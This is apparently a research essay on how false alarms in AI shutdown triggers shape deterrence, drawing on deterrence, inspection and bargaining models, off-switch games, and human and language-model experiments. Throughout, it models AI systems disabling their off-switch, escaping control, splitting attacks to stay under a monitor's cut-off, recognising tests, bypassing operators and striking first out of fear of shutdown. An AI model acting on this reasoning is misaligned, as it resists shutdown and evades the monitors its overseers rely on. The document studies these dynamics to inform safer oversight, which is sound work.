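The slack trigger at 2 fails to deter because an even chance of doubling everything is slightly better than a 98 per cent chance of keeping it. With the hair trigger at −1, an attack has almost no chance of success, but a harmless system has only a 16 per cent chance of getting through the day without being shut down. Holding back is still better than attacking, but any third option with better odds than one in six would beat it, such as disabling the shutdown mechanism first. Holding back beats attacking by the widest margin at 0.65, a slightly more sensitive trigger than the one that minimised losses. With a bigger temptation the best cut-off is lower still, about −0.15 for g = 9.

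The calculation assumes that a shutdown cancels whatever the attack gained. That suits an AI trying to seize a power station, but shutting down an AI that has published stolen documents does not unpublish them. In RAND's terms, the shutdown then punishes the AI without denying it the gain. If the AI keeps its gain either way, it holds back only when g is no larger than q − f, the amount by which attacking raises its risk of shutdown. That difference is 0.68 at a cut-off of 1 but only 0.16 at −1, so the moderate trigger deters an attack with a gain of 0.3 and the hair trigger does not. Since q − f is always less than 1, no cut-off deters an attack whose lasting gain is as large as the value of staying on.

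How often the system is tested also matters. If it faces the cut-off of 1 every day and each shutdown is final, a perfectly behaved system has only an even chance of lasting four days. A false-alarm rate that would be tolerable in a yearly test leaves the system almost no future to protect by behaving well when the test is daily.

### Threats, assurances and innocent suspects

The economist Thomas Schelling made this point informally in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. A threat such as "One more step and I shoot" works only with an unspoken promise not to shoot if the other person stops, which is the assurance that RAND also asks for. Schelling also argued that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. He recalls keeping his children in line with vague warnings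 about his temper, until one of them pointed out that he was already angry and the threat lost all its force.

Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the harm has to look contingent on the victim's behaviour. In the notation above, q − f measures how contingent it is, so f matters as much as q. He worked from cases and analogies without a formula, so he doesn't estimate how many mistakes a threat can survive. A false alarm also interrupts the process he described, in which each day that the opponent stays back and nobody shoots makes a deterrent threat's promise of restraint more believable.

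Economists later asked whether punishment can still work if it sometimes falls on people who did nothing. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel whose firms agree to limit production to keep the price high. The firms can't see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which drops when a firm cheats but also when customers happen to buy less. To protect the agreement, they set a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, all the firms produce more for a set time, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to the agreement.

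If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, none of them gains by cheating, so nobody cheats. Every price war therefore follows weak demand, and every firm knows it. They have to start the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences. Some false alarms are part of what makes the arrangement work, and operators who aimed for none would probably have a trigger too insensitive to deter.

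The comparison with AI has limits, though. The model assumes that firms interact repeatedly, care about later profits, see the same price and know the rule. Most importantly, its punishment is temporary. A firm in a price war can expect its profits to recover, but a deleted system has no future payoffs, so a system that expects deletion after any bad outcome has little reason to follow the rules.

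In a passage about cartels that the blogger yyasuda (2010) quotes in *Green Porter model and APS1986*, the economist David Pearce argues that punishing more often but more mildly separates good behaviour from bad less well. The suspicion score illustrates this. With a cut-off of 1 and a full shutdown, a harmless system loses 16 per cent of what it has on average and an attacker loses 84 per cent. If the cut-off drops to 0 and the penalty to about a third of a full shutdown, the harmless system still loses 16 per cent, but the attacker loses only 31 per cent. Scores between 0 and 1 occur on 34 per cent of ordinary days and 14 per cent of attack days, so penalising them punishes harmless systems more often than attackers.

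Pearce's argument is about penalties and doesn't cover pauses that operators use to find out what happened. Unlike a cartel, which learns nothing from a price war, an operator who halts a system for an hour may learn that the strange server belongs to a storage supplier. The shipping company in the opening example learned this too late.

### A trigger that works makes its own alarms look worse

Arms control inspectors face the same problem when they use imperfect tests to deter a state from cheating on a treaty. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys research that treats a statistical test as a move in a game. In the version with false alarms in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the state complies if its expected loss from a false alarm is smaller than its expected net loss from cheating. If a false alarm and getting caught cause the state equal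 losses, this condition becomes the inequality in the previous calculation.

Avenhaus's model assumes that a false alarm hurts the inspected state less than a proven violation, presumably because an innocent state can clear its name. The state then complies at every false-alarm rate above a certain threshold, and it would be better off complying even if the test always raised an alarm. The inspector chooses the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters, because false alarms hurt both sides. Whether a sensitive shutdown trigger is dangerous therefore depends a good deal on whether operators treat a cleared suspect differently from a guilty one.

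With g = 1 in the suspicion-score example, that lowest rate is about 2.4 per cent, at a cut-off of 1.97. At that cut-off the AI is indifferent between attacking and not, so deterrence would fail if g turned out to be 1.1. Operators can't measure g exactly, so they would want some margin.

Avenhaus also found that the order of moves matters. If the inspector decides each time whether to inspect, neither full compliance nor constant cheating can last. When the state always complies, inspections waste money and produce only false alarms, so the inspector stops, and the state then gains by cheating. The inspector does better by credibly announcing a false-alarm rate in advance and then always inspecting.

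Operators could make the same mistake. Suppose a cut-off of 1 works so well that attacks drop from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Only about one alarm in 1,900 is then real. If operators recalculate the cut-off with the lowest expected loss, still counting a missed attack as 1,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, it rises to 2.15. At that setting the AI's margin for holding back is −0.14, so it attacks. If both sides kept adjusting, they would settle at roughly one attack every 7,000 days, with a trigger just sensitive enough to leave the AI indifferent between attacking and holding back. To do better, operators have to keep a trigger that looks too sensitive judging by recent alarms, which is hard to justify when budgets are being set.

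### When nobody is sure who attacked

The discussion so far has assumed a single suspect, but an alarm at a real company might point to one of several AI agents or to a human intruder, or it might be false. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks. It distinguishes false alarms from attacks that nobody detects and from attacks that the victim blames on the wrong party. In 1998, for example, American investigators traced a series of intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In a 2018 false alarm, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion to the FBI that was actually a security test ordered by the party's own Michigan branch. NORAD made a similar mistake in November 1979.

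The model has several possible attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender sees a noisy signal and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one. Each player knows its own stakes but not the others', and the attackers know how good the defender's detection is. An attacker goes ahead only if its gain exceeds the *increase* in its risk of punishment. With one attacker and one kind of alarm, that increase is (q − f) times the chance that the defender responds.

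Reducing false alarms always improves deterrence in this model, for two reasons that reinforce each other. An alarm becomes better evidence of guilt, so the defender is more willing to act on it, and attacking adds more to the attacker's chance of being punished.

Another result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who then attack more as well. By the same reasoning, if a company runs several AI agents, one badly behaved agent could weaken the deterrent against all of them, even if the agents never communicate.

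Better information can also weaken deterrence. In one example, the United States gets an alarm, a sign of an attack from North Korean servers, in three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases where there was no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. The United States then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the snippet now seems more likely to be false, so the United States responds to it half as often as before, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities. Something similar could happen to operators who sometimes catch an AI system spelling out a plan in its written reasoning. They might read too much into reasoning that shows no such plan.

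Baliga and colleagues also let the defender commit to a retaliation policy in advance, which always reduces attacks. But the defender should not promise to retaliate more after every signal. In their example, a strong signal is three times as likely under attack as without one, and a middling signal is equally likely in both cases. Without commitment, every attacker attacks, and the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. The best policy to commit to is retaliating three times in four after the strong signal and never after the middling one. Retaliating after the middling signal deters nobody, because refraining from attack does not make that signal any less likely. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) applies this result to US policy, advising the government to retaliate hard when the source of an attack is clear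 and hold back when it is not.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the defender will be tempted to use the mild weapon in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have used the strong one. Similarly, an operator with a pause button may use it when a shutdown is called for. This is a fair warning, but it depends heavily on the model's assumption that attackers cannot hit back. A party that suffers retaliation by mistake takes the loss and the game ends, and Baliga and colleagues leave players who both attack and get attacked for later work. If an AI system could do serious harm, a wrongful deletion might start a conflict, and the case for the most destructive weapon would look much weaker.

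### How a trigger wears out

Operators who have seen 189 false alarms for every real one start to ignore them, even if the official cut-off stays at 1. The effect on deterrence depends on which alarms they ignore. Ignoring the weakest is the same as raising the cut-off. If they ignore half of all alarms at random, because they are tired or the dashboard is always red, the false-alarm rate halves to 0.08, the detection rate halves to 0.42, and the AI's margin falls from 0.52 to −0.24. Raising the cut-off to 1.41 would have cut false alarms by the same amount but left detection at 0.72 and the margin at 0.37. At a cut-off of 1, with g = 1, attacking becomes the AI's better option once operators ignore a little over a third of alarms at random.

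Making a shutdown trigger too sensitive can make it less sensitive in practice if operators stop acting on it. Deterrence depends on how often operators act, so the official cut-off matters only if they follow it.

An AI system that knew the cut-off might also adapt by splitting an attack into pieces. Schelling described how children get around an order not to go into the water. They sit on the bank with their feet in, then stand, then wade, and never commit a violation big enough for the parent to punish. Governments do the same with borders and truces, and call the trespass an accident if somebody objects. Suppose the AI takes a quarter of the gain and raises its average score by only a quarter as much, from 0 to 0.5. Under the cut-off of 1, the full attack was clearly a mistake, with a margin of 0.52 against it. The quarter-sized attack is slightly worthwhile, with a margin of −0.02. A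 cut-off of 0 would deter it again, though only by 0.11, and the operators would be shutting down a harmless system every second day.

Schelling suggested that a country that cannot punish every small violation may get by with a reputation for occasionally and unpredictably overreacting, like a booby trap in a random spot. But a booby trap only hurts people who walk where they shouldn't. If operators shut the system down at random one day in ten, whatever its score, holding back and attacking each lose a tenth of their value, so the better option stays the same but by a smaller margin. Random searches are more useful because they mostly find something when there is something to find.

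Even random searches lose their effect if the other side can see them coming. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although according to the model, fines should have covered the cost. Avenhaus thought this was partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to spot the inspectors before they could check anyone. An AI system that can tell a test from real use could avoid being caught in a similar way.

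Generous and colleagues wanted detection methods kept secret for this kind of reason. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, but this conflicts only partly with keeping the methods secret. An AI system would have to know that an attack will probably bring a shutdown and that good behaviour probably won't. It wouldn't have to know which traffic patterns raise the score. Operators could announce f and q and keep the signs secret, although the AI would have little reason to believe the announcement unless it matched the record of past shutdowns.

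## How fear of a mistaken shutdown can give an AI a reason to strike first

In the suspicion-score example, the AI attacks only when it expects to gain by it. Fear can be a motive to attack even when there is nothing to gain. Schelling illustrated this in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to.

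Fear of being attacked can be enough to make a side strike first, even when both sides prefer peace. Suppose peace is worth 0.4 to each side, striking an opponent who holds back is worth 0.3, a fight in which both strike is worth 0.1, and holding back while the other strikes is worth 0. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses these payoffs for the related problem of keeping a war limited. Each side values peace more than a successful surprise attack. But if one side thinks the other will strike with probability x, holding back is worth 0.4(1 − x) and striking is worth 0.3 − 0.2x, so striking is better once x passes one half. Peace and war are both stable, and a false alarm can move the two sides from peace to war.

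### Why the two sides may not reach a deal

Goldstein starts by asking why wars happen at all, since fighting destroys things and both sides should prefer a settlement. In the bargaining model, which he takes from the political scientist James Fearon, two sides dispute a pot worth 1. If side A would win with probability p, and war would destroy a share d of the pot, then war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any deal that gives each of them more than 0.4.

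A deal can fail because the sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the pot, and the AI puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent while the humans put the AI's chance at 40 per cent. The AI then holds out for 0.56 of the pot and the humans for 0.48, which add up to more than the whole. At this level of destruction, no deal is possible once the AI rates its chances more than 25 percentage points higher than the humans do.

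Goldstein thinks humans and an AI are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a conflict. Test scores are a poor guide to the outcome. The fighting might be mostly digital, nobody has fought such a war before, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to machines. Researchers can't read an AI system's plans from its network, and the system may behave unexpectedly outside the conditions of its training. It would also make decisions at a different speed from humans. These factors might just make the odds equally hard for both sides to judge, so he adds reasons their estimates could differ. The two may weigh evidence differently, both have reasons to bluff, and many people will see AI systems as docile and take victory for granted. If the humans are certain they would win, an AI that gives itself more than a one-in-four chance prefers war to any deal they would accept.

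In this model, war requires at least one side to be overconfident. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because two sides that both underestimate their chances of winning have more room for a deal. The argument therefore depends mostly on Goldstein's prediction that humans will be overconfident, which is backed by a few historical parallels, such as the Bay of Pigs.

A deal can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. If AI systems are growing stronger, humans know that the AI can reopen the agreement later, when humans are weaker. That gives them a reason to strike early, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The AI can foresee this and strike first. Goldstein notes that sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, since gradual change may leave room to adjust the terms.

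An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over because it is a source of power. Goldstein compares it to the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that gave a decisive advantage to whoever held it. As an invented example, suppose the AI and the humans divide a pot ten times. The AI now has an even chance of winning a war, and the winner takes every pot from then on, less a fifth lost to damage. War is then worth 4 pots to the AI. If it accepts an off-switch, its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, and the humans can keep it from fighting by offering 0.08 of a pot each round. Even if they gave it the entire first pot, it would end up with about 1.7 pots. The humans might sincerely promise more, but once they had the switch, the AI could not hold them to it. Without the switch, the humans would have to trust the AI to keep its promises.

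Once fighting starts, there may be few obvious places to stop. Schelling thought that limited wars stay limited because both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in exchange for the AI sparing theirs, and that its datacentres may be in human cities. If the AI at the water utility changed the passwords out of fear and the staff then tried to cut its power, neither side would have a customary limit to respect.

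### When attack pays whatever the other side does

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024, Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a bleaker result than the burglar story. They model humanity and an artificial general intelligence as each choosing whether to ignore the other or attack it, meaning to disempower or destroy it permanently. They argue that current law puts the two in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is the better choice for each, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

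Raising the payoff for a surprise attack on a side that holds back from 0.3 to 0.6 produces such a dilemma. Striking is then worth 0.6 − 0.5x, which is more than 0.4(1 − x) for every x. Each side attacks even if it is sure the other is peaceful, so false alarms make no difference. They matter only when each side would hold back if it were sure the other was peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein begin their case for the dilemma with the fact that AI systems are property. An owner whose AI shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. Replacement would end the AI's pursuit of its own goals, so it has a strong incentive to resist. If it does, the government may step in and the conflict grows. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with extra penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to turn it off.

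They also doubt that a bare right not to be shut down would help. People could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems became more capable, and whether it made peace possible would depend heavily on unknown payoffs. They would rather let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that trade makes peace more valuable than victory.

In the invented numbers, trade might raise the value of peace from 0.4 to 0.7. Attacking is then no longer always better, but each side still strikes if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to strike. Trade on that scale removes greed as a motive for attacking but not fear, so false alarms matter again. If peace were worth 1, each side would strike only if it thought the other was more than 80 per cent likely to.

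The essay *From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that the basic model has only a unified humanity and a single AI, each with two choices. Limiting each side to two choices is probably the most serious simplification, because most real responses to a warning fall between ignoring it and destroying the other side.

### An AI that wants what its operators want

An AI can have a reason to get around its off-switch even if it has no goals of its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human, or it can tell her the plan and wait, which leaves her free to switch it off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

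Suppose the AI thinks its plan is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting alone is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A human who never errs would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8. If she errs with probability e, whichever kind of plan it is, waiting is worth

0.8(1 − e) − 0.2e = 0.8 − e.

The AI therefore defers to her only if e is below 0.2. More generally, with these stakes, it defers only if her chance of being wrong is lower than the chance that its plan is bad. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will not defer to a human who errs one time in fifty, even if its confidence is unjustified.

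*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the value of waiting under any pattern of human error, so the two kinds of mistake can have different rates. If the human stops a good plan with probability f and allows a bad one with probability m, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − f) − 0.2m, and the AI defers only if 4f + m is less than 1. False alarms count four times as much as missed bad plans because the AI thinks good plans are four times as likely.

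Now suppose the operators stop any plan whose suspicion score is above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 1, both error rates are 16 per cent and waiting is worth 0.64, which is just enough for the AI to defer. At a cut-off of 0, the operators stop half of all good plans, waiting is worth 0.40, and the AI goes ahead without them. If the operators were cautious enough to set the cut-off below about 0.76, even an AI with the best intentions would bypass them.

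The AI has a reason to defer only because the human's decision gives it information about its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if she pressed the button at random, waiting for her decision could never beat the better of the AI's other two options, which are acting without waiting and switching itself off. A shutdown trigger with many false alarms comes close to a button pressed at random. They also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off-switch. An AI that considers its operators as unreliable as a toddler has the same reason to ignore them, even if it is wrong about them.

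Designers could make the AI less sure of itself, which strengthens its reason to wait. But an AI that is too unsure does less useful work, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

#### When each side knows something the other does not

The human in the original game knows everything relevant to the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, an AI helps a person delete files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

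| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a person with version 1.0 always stops it, because running unknown code has an average payoff of -1 for her. Half the time this is a false alarm, because the code was legacy and would have worked. Always waiting has an expected payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. The AI therefore bypasses the human when the code is legacy, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

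The problem would disappear if the AI could tell her which code it has. She would then run only the two combinations that work, and always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it observes loses nothing by always deferring. But in some of their cases, giving the AI one extra message to send, or giving the human more information, makes the AI wait less often.

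*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who first sends the AI examples of her preferences, from which the AI estimates what she wants. If she sometimes errs, the AI defers only if it is still uncertain about her preferences. If messages also carry a penalty, an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes, because it would incur the penalty and learn nothing. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an AI that kept only its single best guess never deferred, while AIs that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

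Benavoli and colleagues count any failure to defer as disabling the off-switch, which overstates the danger. A program that deletes a file without asking, for example, has not prevented anyone from shutting it down. These models show when an AI has no reason to ask permission, which is weaker than showing that it has a reason to fight.

### The price of escape

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI with its own goals and asks how much reward it would give up to avoid being shut down. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps running. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.99 a reward one step later counts for 1 per cent less. At each step, humans shut it down permanently with probability p. It can instead escape their control, for a one-off penalty C, and run forever.

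If the AI stays under control, its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it escapes, it gets γ/(1 − γ) − C. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a shutdown risk p of 1 per cent at each step, staying is worth 50.25 and escaping is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore does better by escaping if C is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward.

Saklakov treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, but for a well-behaved system that risk is the false-alarm rate, which operators can lower. If they cut it to 0.1 per cent, staying is worth about 91, and the largest loss the AI would accept in a fight falls to about 8. At roughly 0.01 per cent, it would accept no loss. So an AI that cares a lot about the future may still be unwilling to fight for it if needless shutdowns are rare enough.

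The model makes escape look more attractive than it would often be, partly because it assumes that takeover always succeeds. If a failed takeover ended everything, the AI would need a chance of success above 51 per cent at the 1 per cent risk, and above 92 per cent at the 0.1 per cent risk, even if takeover had no other drawbacks. The model also assumes that humans are as likely to shut down a system that behaves well as one that is preparing to escape, so the threat of shutdown can't deter the AI as it does when attacks are more likely than good behaviour to trigger a shutdown.

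Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. He derives from this that no stable peace exists if escape is at least as good for the AI as staying, because the humans will shut it down first, but that peace can last if escape is worse. Under this assumption, a false alarm in the ordinary sense can't happen. Real operators would have to guess the AI's incentives, and Saklakov acknowledges that suspicion could lead them to shut down an AI that had no desire to fight.

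### How each side's fear feeds the other's

Saklakov keeps the shutdown risk fixed, but remarks that an AI expecting a human attack in effect faces a higher risk. The suspicion score can be used to trace this effect. With the same costs as before, operators who expect an attack on one day in 1,000 set the cut-off at 1. If they come to expect an attack on one day in 100, the best cut-off drops to about −0.16 and the false-alarm rate rises from 16 to 56 per cent.

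The AI can hold back or try to disable the switch. The table gives the chance of success above which the AI does better by trying, assuming that the attempt itself carries no penalty, success makes the AI safe and failure is final. The figures for daily tests use Saklakov's formula with γ = 0.99.

| Believed chance of attack per day | Best cut-off | False-alarm rate | Success chance needed, one test | Success chance needed, daily tests |
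|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.15 | 2% | 98% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | −0.16 | 56% | 44% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 | −1.36 | 91% | 9% | 1.1% |

Suppose an AI faces one test and has an even chance of disabling its off switch. If the operators believe that attacks come on one day in 1,000, the AI holds back. If they believe attacks come on one day in 100 and set the shutdown trigger to match, it tries to disable the switch. The tipping point is about one day in 136. The operators' suspicion may have been wrong at the start, but acting on it gives the AI a reason to attack. Operators who follow the same reasoning would then expect an attack for certain and have no reason to let the system run.

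A few alarms could be enough to reach the tipping point. Suppose the operators hear of two unexplained alarms at other companies that run the same AI. An alarm, meaning a score above 1, is 5.3 times as likely on an attack day as on an ordinary one. If the operators treat each alarm as evidence about their own copy, the first raises their suspicion from one in 1,000 to one in 190, and the second raises it to one in 37. But harmless systems trip this alarm on 16 per cent of days, so such reports would be constant. Operators who heard about the alarms but never about the quiet days would pass the tipping point even if no AI had done anything.

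The process can also start with the AI. Its choice depends on the false-alarm rate it expects, so a forged work order or a rumour of a stricter policy could have the same effect as a real change. Precautions against shutdown can also make false alarms more frequent. If an AI makes a backup of itself, and this raises its average score on ordinary days from 0 to 0.5, a cut-off of 1 stops it on 31 per cent of those days instead of 16. Similarly, when American bombers started their engines as a precaution in 1980, anyone watching from Moscow could have mistaken this for preparation to attack.

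The operators' calculation counts each needless shutdown as one unit of harm and leaves out its effect on the AI's next decision. If that effect is real, the cut-off that looks best to them is too sensitive. Raising it a long way wouldn't solve the problem, because a trigger that is too insensitive no longer deters the AI.

### What could keep the spiral from starting

An AI that gives no weight to its own continuation has no motive to strike first. Saklakov finds the same for an AI that cares little about the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, escaping is never worthwhile, even when the risk of shutdown is 50 per cent a step. An AI also does not escape if its goals include a large enough penalty for harming or disobeying people. If only the operators are afraid, they may shut the AI down needlessly, but it will not fight back.

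How far this helps depends on how easily developers can build such systems. Saklakov relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which he summarises as showing that for almost all reward functions the best policy avoids shutdown. But the theorem concerns goals drawn at random, and developers don't choose goals that way. They can train a system to accept being stopped, though experiments would have to show whether the training holds under pressure. A system with no wish to survive can also still resist shutdown. The water utility's AI resisted because it cared about reservoir levels and couldn't pump water once stopped. The robot in the off-switch game cares only about its human, but it still bypasses her when she makes mistakes too often.

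A weak AI may have a motive to strike first but be unable to act on it. Goldstein thinks systems much weaker than humans would pose little risk for this reason. In the table, an AI with a 5 per cent chance of success holds back in every row if it faces a single test. With daily tests, it would still try at a believed attack rate of one in 100, since it is very unlikely to last long anyway. The AI's estimate of its chances also matters. A weak system that overrates itself could do damage in a failed attempt, and the attempt would make operators more suspicious of every similar system.

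A weak AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait, but the risk of a mistaken shutdown limits how long it can do so. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of escaping now and would have a 90 per cent chance in 100 days. If false alarms create a 1 per cent risk of shutdown each day, it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. Waiting therefore gives it a 33 per cent chance of escape, so it does better to try now. If the daily risk is 0.1 per cent, waiting raises its chance of escape to 81 per cent. Fewer false alarms would thus give the operators another 100 days, but they would then face a stronger opponent unless they had used the time to change the AI's goals or limit its power.

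Disclosure is the remaining response. In the tipping example, the operators' belief was mistaken, and evidence that brought the probability they gave it back below one in 136 would stop the spiral. Telling the water utility's AI that the stop would last two hours might have done the same. Goldstein recommends better measurement of what AI systems can do and more research into how they work internally. In Garber and colleagues' model, full disclosure makes deferring optimal.

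But the AI in that model has no reason to lie, because it wants what the human wants. An AI with conflicting goals would claim to be harmless whether or not it was, so the operators would need evidence that it could not fake. Disclosure also can't help when the truth is alarming. Operators who learned for certain that their AI would gain by escaping would have a better reason to shut it down than any false alarm could provide, and an AI that learned of a planned deletion would have a better reason to resist. Goldstein argues more generally that shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides have perfect information.

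## Experiments with people and AI models that misread each other

The calculations so far assume that players know the odds and reason correctly from them. Researchers have also tested how people and language models (AI systems trained on text, like those behind chatbots) play games in which an unfriendly act may be an accident.

### People who couldn't tell an accident from an attack

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a game for money, with 30 points worth a dollar. In each round a player could cooperate, which cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the group, or defect, which cost and gave nothing. Each pair played until a random draw ended the game, after about eight rounds on average.

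In most groups the computer also reversed one move in eight at random. A player learned when the computer reversed her own move, but not when it reversed her partner's. If he defected, she had to guess whether he had meant to. Strictly speaking, an accidental defection is not a false alarm, since she really did lose the gift, but it raises the same question about the other side's intent.

Because the computer sometimes reversed moves, a partner who always meant to cooperate had about a 66 per cent chance of seeming to defect at least once in eight rounds, but only about a 10 per cent chance of seeming to defect twice in a row. Waiting for a second consecutive defection therefore avoids retaliation for most accidents, and many players did wait. When the gift was worth 8 points, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in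 a group where the computer never reversed a move. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

To find out whether this patience earned more points, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies the players were using, then simulated how many points per game each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies in its group.

| Strategy | Gift of 3 | Gift of 5 | Gift of 8 |
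|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Defect once after one defection | 2.40 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Defect once after two in a row | 1.53 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 3.02 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Defect forever after two in a row | 2.37 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Defect forever after three in a row | 1.79 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

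When the gift is largest, waiting for a second defection adds only 2 per cent if the punishment lasts one round. If the punishment is permanent, waiting for a second bad round adds 16 per cent, and waiting for a third adds 22 per cent. The permanent strategies count defections by either player, so a player's own accidents can also trigger them. Waiting helps most when the response can't be undone. By this logic, an operator whose only option is deletion should want a second sign much more than an operator who can pause the system for an hour.

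The advantage disappears when cooperation is worth little. With a gift of 3 points, players who always defected did best, and those who waited for a second defection before retaliating did worse than those who retaliated after the first. This agrees with Salib and Goldstein's argument that peace has to be valuable before either side will risk much for it.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how frequent errors can be before players cooperate less. With the largest gift, players cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds when there were no errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight.

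In the group with the largest gift, 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds, although always defecting earned the least of any strategy in the table. Fudenberg and colleagues think these players cooperated too rarely to learn that it would earn them more. Operators who shut a system down at every alarm and never investigate would have the same problem, because they would never see what the system would have done if left running.

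The result may not apply directly to AI systems, because patience can be exploited. A player who punishes only after two defections in a row never punishes a partner who defects every other round, though hardly anyone tried this. At the two larger gift sizes, players could also have earned slightly more than with any strategy they used by opening with a defection and then cooperating patiently. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such tricks don't fit people's intuitions about cooperation. An AI system that searches systematically for gains might not share those intuitions.

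The other reason is that no single defection could do much damage. A player who misjudged a hostile partner lost a gift worth at most 27 cents and went on to the next round. Operators who wait for a second sign that an AI is locking them out may lose the chance to respond. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for patience when a warning concerns recoverable harm, but it provides almost no evidence about how to respond to warnings of a takeover.

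The result itself seems solid. Camerer and colleagues repeated the study in 2016 as part of a project on laboratory economics, and FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful. That means the effect they tested was statistically significant and in the same direction as in the original study.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

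In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and the models' behavior depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

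Kenneth Payne of King's College London wanted longer games, in which each side could build a reputation and misjudge the other's. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. Then each announced an intention and privately chose an action that didn't have to match it. They picked from 30 described options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and ground war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but didn't show the models the scores.

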